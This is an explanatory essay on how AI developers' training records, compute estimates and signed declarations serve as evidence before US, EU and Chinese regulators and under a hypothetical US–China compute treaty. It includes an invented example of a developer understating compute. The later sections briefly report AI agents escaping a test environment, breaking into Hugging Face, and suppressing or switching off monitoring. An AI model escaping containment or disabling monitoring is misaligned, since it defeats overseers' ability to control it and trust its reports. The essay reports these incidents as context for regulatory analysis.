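# AI developers' own training records as evidence, before domestic regulators and between rival states

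## What training records are and who has to believe them

An AI developer keeps records when it trains a large model. Some are long technical files, such as the list of texts in the training data or the log of which computers ran on which days. Others are statements of a page or two that an executive signs and sends to a government. All of these are called provenance records, a term for any record of the data, code, computation, hardware and dates involved in making a model.

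Governments care about these records mainly as evidence of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications). It is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. Domestic reporting laws and treaty proposals therefore both use compute thresholds, above which a legal duty or a treaty limit applies.

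The prover is the party that must show it complied, and the verifier is the party that must decide whether to believe it. Under a domestic law, these are the developer and the regulator. Under a treaty, the verifier is a rival state, which must consider that the developer's own government may be helping to falsify the records. In both settings, the evidence usually starts as self-attestation, a developer's statement that its records are true, made without an outside check. It starts this way because the developer owns or rents the machines that write the records.

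### What a developer writes down

Training a model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Software feeds the model text in batches and adjusts it slightly after each batch. Chips fail, software has bugs, and a run sometimes goes wrong for reasons nobody understands at first. Most training records exist because engineers need them when this happens.

The data manifest lists the datasets used in training, with the source and size of each and often a digital fingerprint of every file. Developers measure size in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. An English word averages a little more than one token. Developers keep the training code in version-control software, which gives each saved version an identifier, so an engineer can later name the exact version that ran. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and training does not adjust, such as the number of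 layers in the model or the number of tokens in a batch.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. Engineers save one at regular intervals so that if training fails, they lose hours of work rather than weeks. For a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the parameters alone take up a terabyte, and the extra data needed to resume training makes the checkpoint several times larger. Storing every checkpoint is expensive, so a developer has an innocent reason to delete most of them.

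A scheduler assigns jobs to machines and logs how many chips each job occupied and for how long. Multiplying the two gives chip-hours, the unit cloud companies use for billing. Meters in the data centre record electricity use, usually for a whole hall or building rather than for a single job.

Another record is the signed summary, a short statement of what the developer trained, when, and with how much compute. It is the only one of these records that a developer writes for outsiders. The others serve engineers and accountants, which makes them more credible, since a developer that keeps wrong logs makes its own work harder. But someone with administrator access can edit any of them or keep a second set, and a summary can be no more reliable than the files it is based on.

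### From parameters and tokens to training compute

Engineers estimate the total number of operations in a large training run from the size of the model and the amount of text, rather than counting them one at a time. Let N be the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and let D be the number of tokens the model processes.

Each token costs a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass the model predicts what comes next. It multiplies each parameter by a number arriving from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. In the backward pass the software traces the error in that prediction back through the layers. Every parameter now takes a multiplication and an addition to carry the error to the layer before, and another multiplication and addition to work out how the parameter itself should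 change. That makes 4 more. Six operations per parameter per token, over N parameters and D tokens, give

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The estimate is good enough for most purposes, but several details matter to a treaty drafter. It leaves out the attention step, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. For a large model, this step is a small share of the compute on texts of ordinary length and a larger share on very long ones. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so N has to be the number in use, which can be a small fraction of the number in the file. D counts tokens processed, so a text that the model processes twice counts twice. The formula covers a single run, but failed runs, trial runs and the reinforcement learning that follows the main run all add compute, and the drafter would have to specify which of them count.

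The same total can also be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the operations each chip performed per second. The last figure is the average rate the chips sustained in practice. It is well below the peak rate in the manufacturer's specification because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

### An invented treaty and an invented cheat

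Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that caps any training run at 10^26 FLOP. A developer in one state declares that it trained a model with 5×10^11 parameters on 2×10^13 tokens, using 20,000 chips for 87 days. The developer's government passes this declaration to the other state.

The verifier can check the arithmetic. The first route gives 6 × 5×10^11 × 2×10^13 = 6×10^25 FLOP. For the second, 87 days is about 7.5 million seconds, and 20,000 chips that each sustain 4×10^14 FLOP per second for that long perform about 6×10^25 FLOP. The two results agree, at 60 per cent of the cap.

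In the compliant version of the story, the declared figures are true. In the cheating version, the developer declared the same figures but used 5×10^13 tokens and 50,000 chips.

| | Declared | What the cheating developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5×10^11 | 5×10^11 |
| Tokens processed | 2×10^13 | 5×10^13 |
| Chips | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Days | 87 | 87 |
| Chip-hours | 41.8 million | 104.4 million |
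| Training compute | 6×10^25 FLOP | 1.5×10^26 FLOP |

To cheat, the developer only has to divide two entries, tokens and chips, by 2.5. Both calculations still agree, so the arithmetic check would catch only someone who changed one figure and forgot the other. The size of the model and the length of the run are the same in both versions, so checking the model file or the run's dates would not reveal the cheat. The model would probably perform somewhat better than one trained on the reported amount of text, but a rival that sees only the finished product cannot easily tell whether more text or better methods made the difference.

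If the developer fears that the other side can count its chips, it can instead declare all 50,000 and claim that each sustained only 1.6×10^14 FLOP per second, which again comes to 6×10^25 FLOP. The run would look oddly inefficient to the verifier, which is suspicious, though some runs really are inefficient.

### Who made it, is it true, and what does it leave out

It helps to keep three questions about a record apart, because evidence that settles one of them often does nothing for the others.

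One question is who made the record. If the developer's chief executive signs the declaration and the signature is valid, the verifier knows where the document came from and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show whether the declaration is true, because a cheating developer would sign too. Conversely, if an employee leaks the scheduler's logs anonymously, they might be accurate even though no one can establish where they came from.

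Whether the record is true is a separate question. In the cheating version, the entries for tokens and chips are false, and a verifier who could see the real logs or count the real chips would discover this.

The third question is whether the record leaves something out. A developer can cheat this way without making a false entry. Suppose the 50,000 chips are split between two buildings, 20,000 in one and 30,000 in the other, and train the same model at the same time. The first building's logs correctly show 20,000 chips, 87 days and 2×10^13 tokens, but they omit the second building, where the other 60 per cent of the computation took place. A data manifest can similarly list 2×10^13 tokens of text correctly but omit that the model went through that text two and a half times.

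For a compute cap, omission is the hardest of the three to rule out. Complying with the treaty means that no training run exceeded the limit on any of the state's chips, including chips the verifier doesn't know about, so an accurate record of one run cannot establish compliance. A domestic regulator has more ways than a rival state to find an undisclosed data center or make it risky to hide one.

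### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

No such treaty exists, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are talking again. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes that affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached up to then, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considered the gap before that agreement remarkably long.

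China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further round of dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House text uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the text does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

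On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November talks to settle which events a side must report, how fast, with what information, and what should follow if it fails to report (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Expectations in Washington were lower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said at about the same time that the talks had been at a technical level and that there was nothing to announce, as IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should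 do on receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some minimal guardrails but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described the most specific result, saying afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed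 out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work.

It is less clear whether the dialogue itself held its November round. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions no separate session. Five days later, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the two governments should discuss next, with a caption that still listed the next round as due in November.

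The published terms don't provide for verification. They set no limit on training compute, don't require either side to hand over training records, and don't allow for inspections. Sharing test methods would show each government how the other examines its models, but not what the examinations found. The incident channel would at least carry claims about particular models, but an alert is also a self-attestation, made by a government instead of a developer. Omission is again the difficulty, because a month without alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the other side kept an incident quiet. Without an agreed definition of an incident, neither government could easily show that the other had failed to report one. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a conversation about the unofficial AI talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years, a speaker, Edelman,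 said that the two governments don't trust each other on these issues and talk because they share an interest in doing so.

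## Why a domestic regulator can accept a developer's own record

Governments routinely accept records that companies make about themselves. A company writes its own accounts, tax return and pollution log, and officials look closely at only a few of them. Officials can rely on the rest because the company has a legal duty to keep and file the record, and a false entry can bring a penalty. They can also demand the files behind the record and question the staff. Employees who report a lie have some legal protection, injured parties can sue, and if the company disputes any of this, an independent court decides.

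Laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) now extend part of this system to developers. These laws differ considerably in how much developers must disclose about training.

### Thresholds and filings

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties and all of the fines apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

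A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering such things as the release date, the intended uses and the results of risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

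None of these documents has to contain a compute figure, a data manifest or a log. The developer works out for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 FLOP. The invented developer that declared 6×10^25 FLOP but used 1.5×10^26 wouldn't need to file a false number in California. It could skip the transparency report, as a company below the threshold may, and the state would have no document to check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify which companies they cover.

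New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 developers can register under it but do not yet have to submit reports. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The act has the same compute threshold as California's, and amendments in March 2026 added the same revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones will send confidential risk summaries every quarter, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. They must also file a disclosure statement, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*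 (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. The department might use this power to require more detailed records than the act lists.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the record that a compute treaty would need. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, the training time and a description of the data. Article 91 allows the Commission to request this documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If this information is insufficient, Article 92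 allows the Commission to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and to appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fuller text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* extends the fines to "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request, which covers omissions. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. The invented developer would have to notify the Commission in either version of the story, since both 6×10^25 and 1.5×10^26 exceed the European threshold. It could still understate the amount, but it would do so in a file that officials can request.

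China's rules have no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and complete a security assessment. The provider may carry out the assessment itself. Under 2024 guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which a national standard has since replaced, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent had to pass. During an inspection, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data.

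A Chinese regulator learns more about data than about compute. The measures don't cover a company that trains a model without offering it to the public. The algorithm rules cap the fine for filing false material at 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The regulator can also cancel the filing and suspend the service, which would hurt a large company far more.

| | Threshold | What the developer files | Who may check | Maximum penalty |
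|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Public framework and transparency reports; confidential risk summaries; incident reports | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Registration and disclosure statement; similar reports, with incidents due in 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
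| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | Notification within two weeks; technical documentation on request | European Commission, with outside experts if it chooses | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI measures | No compute figure; public services that could influence opinion | Algorithm filing and security assessment | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | 100,000 yuan for a false filing, plus suspension; other laws allow more |

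### Liability for a false statement

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A false compute figure would break the ban only if a court agreed that it misled people about one of these subjects, which is arguable but far from certain.

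More general federal laws in the United States apply to any kind of record, including a scheduler's log. A person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, and one who falsifies or destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20. These laws apply to the individual who signs the statement or edits the file as well as to the company.

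### What regulators demanded in 2026

A regulator that doubts a developer's summary can ask for the underlying files. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. These are a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before suing anyone, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce them. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

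Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony makes a false record harder to maintain because each witness has to give an account that fits the documents and the other witnesses' accounts, often without knowing which documents the agency already has.

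California went further and sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The case centres on the July escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

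If the allegation is right, compelled disclosure revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure. The two counts may rest on different definitions or dates, and no court has ruled on them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major lab has identified. A judge can order both sides to produce evidence on the dispute, and also protects the developer if the regulator has misread its files, which gives an honest company a reason to cooperate.

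The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions, which apply to every kind of business. Other states have sued OpenAI on similar grounds. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes Florida's suit, which alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. A developer that lies has to keep its account consistent across several authorities, which can also compare what it tells them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

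### Employees who know the record is false

Officials can demand a file only if they suspect it exists. Employees often know that it does, and SB 53 protects some of them. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain managers that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop such an employee from reporting this. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their report.

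An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then show, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Without this shift in the burden of proof, a company could claim the employee had performed poorly and leave the employee to disprove it.

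SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the job scheduler, and who would know that 50,000 chips were in use instead of 20,000, may not qualify. That engineer can still rely on California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. New York's final act contains no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers covers breaches of the AI Act.

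### When lying pays

Economists who study law enforcement usually describe deterrence with a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that the lie comes to light, F the total penalty if it does, and G the gain from lying. A developer that cares only about money has no reason to lie if

p × F > G

Suppose a false record is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because it allows an earlier release. A single $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain, even if detection were certain. Fines under SB 53 apply per violation, but to outweigh the gain, the state would need to prove more than 50 violations at the maximum fine, or more than 500 if the developer expected only a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. California's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so matching the gain would take 20,000 violations by one defendant. A court might reach that number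 if it counted every misled customer.

Now let the developer have a worldwide turnover of $50 billion and face the maximum European fine of 3 per cent, which is $1.5 billion. Lying stops paying once

p > $50 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 3.3%

so a chance of detection of one in 30 is enough. The Commission can of course impose less than the maximum. If the developer expected a tenth of it, $150 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three.

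The European fine could be large enough to explain why a regulator trusts a developer's record, but the Californian fine is far too small. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, F must exceed $500 million, so if the fine is $1 million, more than $499 million must come from other losses. In its suit, California seeks restitution and the surrender of profits, but returning the gain is a weak deterrent because a developer that isn't caught keeps everything. A developer that returns $50 million and pays a $1 million fine loses $51 million, which deters it only if the chance of detection is above 98 per cent. Private damages, lost customers, cancelled government contracts and court orders that delay a product can cost much more.

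The probability of detection also depends on how many people know. Falsifying a large training run takes the cooperation of engineers, data centre staff, accountants and probably a lawyer. If 40 people know about it and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent. Colleagues influence one another, so the chances aren't independent, and if the team is frightened or loyal, the chance of a report might be much lower. But at 55 per cent, the total penalty needs to exceed only about $90 million, which lawsuits and lost business could plausibly cost a large company.

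The inequality also treats the company as one person. The $50 million goes mainly to shareholders, while the executive who signs and the engineer who edits the log risk prison or their careers for a small share of it. Lying may therefore be profitable for the company but not worth the risk to the people whose help it needs. Their personal risk probably explains more of why a domestic regulator can accept the record than any fine in the AI laws does. That risk depends on prosecutors being willing to charge them, which a domestic regulator can normally count on but a rival state cannot.

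All this changes the record's evidential weight, which is how many times more likely the record is to appear if the developer complied than if it cheated. If nearly every compliant developer would file a certain statement, but only one cheating developer in 20 would, the ratio is about 20. If every cheating developer would file it too, the ratio is about 1, and the same wording gives the regulator no evidence of compliance.

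### The case that self-reporting is weak at home too

A sceptic can reply that enforcement works this way in banking or tax, but that AI regulators have few of the same tools. The legislative history of these laws supports the sceptic. The California Legislature's bill analysis shows that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and added the good-faith exemption. New York cut its maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state requires developers to report the compute figure that decides whether its law applies. Both keep incident reports out of public records, so journalists and rival companies cannot spot a false one.

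Records can also be wrong when nobody has lied. According to Bonta's complaint, which Boone recounts, OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Penalties that deter people from falsifying a log help with software that has stopped writing one only if they also push the company to check.

Outside audits are the obvious remedy, but in December 2026 most of the arrangements for them are still being prepared. Illinois passed a law in July requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), starting in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). California adopted standards for AI auditors in September, but its registry of auditors is not due until 2029,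 and a software trade association objected that the state was setting up its own regime while international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). New York has launched a centre for independent safety testing of frontier models (PYMNTS, *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline*, 2026), and its Attorney General has set up an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

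A domestic regulator can accept a developer's record provisionally because the developer and its staff stay within reach of the courts for years. A doubt that arises later can still lead to a subpoena, as it did for OpenAI within about ten weeks of the July break-in. Any future employee dispute, lawsuit or change of government could also expose a false record. However, the filings themselves are thin, and the system remains untried for training compute. The FTC's demands and California's suit concern safety incidents and promises to the public, and neither depends on how many operations a training run took.

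## What is lost when the reader is a rival state

Courts, penalties and employees make it risky for a developer to lie to a domestic regulator in its training records. A rival state cannot rely on these checks, and the developer's own government may have helped to write the records.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor large training runs and treats domestic regulation and verification between states separately. Between states, another government or an international body does the checking, and the system has to withstand state hacking groups that attack hardware, software and the chip supply chain.

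*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checks between rival states, makes worst-case assumptions about both parties. The prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all of its country's companies, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's code, training data and model weights (the parameters that training produced). The verifier therefore has to guard against forged records, while the prover has to guard against inspections used for espionage. Few governments control their companies this completely, but a verifier that cannot see how closely the prover's government and companies work together cannot safely assume that they collude less.

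### A cheat that wants to look honest

Both works make the verifier's job easier by assuming that the prover is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to go on looking compliant. The idea comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such a party has to avoid being caught even once, unlike an openly hostile attacker, which can fail and try again. Weak checks can therefore still deter it if there are many of them. If each random check has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the cheat, 60 independent checks expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent.

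Deterrence then follows the same inequality for a state as for a company at home, but when a state fails a check, the cause may be unclear. Someone may have swapped a file, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. If the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, exposure does it little harm, but the treaty soon collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a breach. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal, and agreeing on stages of further disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. A regulator at home can resolve the same doubt by demanding the files and questioning the staff.

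### Subpoenas, courts, penalties and insiders across a border

The Federal Trade Commission can ask a judge to make Anthropic or OpenAI answer its demands, but it has no such power over a developer in Hangzhou, nor does China's internet regulator over one in San Francisco. The United States and China both belong to the Hague Evidence Convention, under which courts request evidence from one another in civil cases, but a state may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. China's Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Export control officials already have this problem because, according to Tech Policy Press, visits to verify how chipmaking equipment is used require approval once the equipment has entered China.

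There is also no court with jurisdiction over both states unless both consent. China has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States withdrew its own acceptance in the 1980s. They could agree in an AI treaty to let the court settle their disputes, but the loser could ignore the judgment. The winner would then have to turn to the UN Security Council, where the loser could veto enforcement.

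Penalties are limited to what the wronged state can do by itself. A regulator loses little by fining a company, but a state that punishes another state usually suffers some harm itself. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider sanctions, covert attempts to overthrow a government, limited strikes, invasion and a matching arms build-up, all of them burdensome to the state that chooses them. Withdrawing from the treaty is less burdensome, but it also frees the cheating state from the limit. For an AI agreement, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests graduated steps such as more inspections or the suspension of market access. These would hurt an economy or a government but would hardly touch the executive who signed the declaration. The personal risk that does much to deter false records at home disappears unless the offender's own government prosecutes.

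An engineer can carry a log across a border, but may lose whistleblower protection by giving it to a rival state. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists such protection among the ways to check developers' claims. California protects an employee who reports to its Attorney General, but the same employee could face up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage if they sent the same logs to the Chinese embassy. China's criminal law allows life imprisonment for espionage. A treaty could oblige each state to protect people who report to the other side, but a state would be most tempted to break that obligation when it had the most to hide.

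If 40 people know about a false record and fear lowers each one's chance of reporting it from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one reports it falls from about 55 per cent to about 4 per cent. A government can also choose those 40 people from staff who already hold security clearances.

Finally, a government can order the false record itself and make other authorities' data agree with it. It can have the grid operator revise its electricity data and the customs office revise its chip import figures, and it can classify any data that still contradicts the record. An auditor who needs a licence from that government would have trouble objecting.

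### When the firm cheats and when the state does

The developer in the earlier example declared 6×10^25 FLOP but used 1.5×10^26, exceeding the treaty cap of 10^26. How much its country's laws help a rival state depends on who else knew the true figure.

The developer may have deceived its own government too. That government then has good reason to investigate, because it would face retaliation for a treaty breach that benefited only the company. Its subpoenas and fines, and the reports it receives from employees, all serve the rival's interest. California's suit against OpenAI is an example of such pressure, although it concerns safety incidents. The rival still depends on the government to pass on what it learns. If officials quietly fine the company without telling the rival, they have begun to tolerate the breach.

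Toleration can also start earlier, when officials suspect the truth and choose not to look, perhaps because they regard the new model as a national asset. This leaves very little evidence, because nobody has to forge a document or issue an order. The regulator accepts the summary, schedules no audit and lets a complaint lapse. The country's laws remain as strict as before, and a foreign reader cannot tell whether the regulator searched and found nothing or never searched.

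In the worst case, the government directed the training run, perhaps for its armed forces. Prosecutors and security services then protect the false record and pursue the whistleblower. An official stamp on the declaration makes it look more reliable but gives the rival no evidence of whether it is true.

Domestic enforcement therefore helps a foreign reader only when the firm has acted alone. Under a compute treaty, breaches that the firm's government permitted or ordered are at least as serious a concern, because a government that wants a strategic advantage is more likely to permit or order a breach than to be its victim.

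### How far a clean record should move a rival

Evidential weight puts a number on this loss:

evidential weight = P(record, if the prover complied) ÷ P(record, if the prover cheated)

The verifier multiplies its earlier odds of compliance by this ratio to get its new odds. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a verifier starts out 70 per cent confident that the prover complied, which is odds of 7 to 3. It then receives a clean record, meaning a complete and consistent set of files with a total below the cap. An honest prover manages this in 95 per cent of cases and otherwise has lost logs or faulty meters. At home, let courts and insiders make lying so hard that only 10 per cent of cheats can produce a clean record. The weight is 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5, and the new belief is

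(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.665 ÷ 0.695 ≈ 96%

Now let a government help, so that 90 per cent of cheats can produce one. The weight falls to about 1.06:

(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.665 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 71%

The verifier has received the same file in both cases and has learned almost nothing from it in the second.

A real rival wouldn't know which kind of breach to fear, but it can average over them, using 10 per cent for a firm acting alone and 90 per cent for a firm with its government's help or tolerance. It can also work out what to believe if the record is not clean.

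| If there is a breach, chance that the firm acted alone | Cheats that produce a clean record | Evidential weight of a clean record | Belief after a clean record | Belief after an irregular record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10% | 9.5 | 96% | 11% |
| One in two | 50% | 1.9 | 82% | 19% |
| One in five | 74% | 1.3 | 75% | 31% |
| None | 90% | 1.06 | 71% | 54% |

All the inputs are invented, but the result depends far more on how easily a cheat can produce a clean record than on how reliably an honest prover does. The last column matters for enforcement because a regulator whose belief drops from 70 to 11 per cent has grounds for an investigation, while a rival left at 54 per cent can't tell a faulty meter from a treaty violation and would be rash to accuse anyone.

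Asking for more declarations of the same kind adds little. Five clean annual declarations, each with a weight of 1.06, would raise belief from 70 to about 75 per cent if they were independent. The real increase would be smaller, because a government that can falsify one declaration can falsify the next. A record is stronger evidence to a rival state only if it contains something that a government would find hard to forge.

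The arithmetic also doesn't determine how high the final figure has to be. Daley calls this a political judgement, as it was when Washington and Moscow disagreed in 1963 over how many nuclear inspections were enough. A domestic opponent of a treaty can always argue that 96 per cent is too low.

### The cost of showing more

A rival that cannot rely on the summary can ask to see the logs, the data manifest and the machines. Coe and Vaynman explain why states so often refuse such requests. An agreement has to be transparent enough for the monitoring state to detect cheating, but secure enough that the monitored state doesn't expose itself to attack or to a better-informed arms race. They call this conflict the transparency–security tradeoff.

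In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit from keeping the agreement, G the gain from successful arming compared with punishment, and k the cost of the attempt. Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to later periods, an agreement can deter cheating if

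[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The bracket on the left is the chance that the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, either because the cheating succeeds, which everyone in the model then sees, or because monitoring catches it first. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. If λ = 20 per cent and, in invented units, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so τ must be at least 62.5 per cent. But a secretly trained AI model may stay secret after it is finished. If only monitoring can reveal it, the left side falls to 10τ and τ must be at least 70 per cent.

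Besides this minimum, monitoring also has a maximum, because it shows the other state things that would help it in a conflict. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If the prover in this example could safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance of detection, the two states would have no deal to make. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

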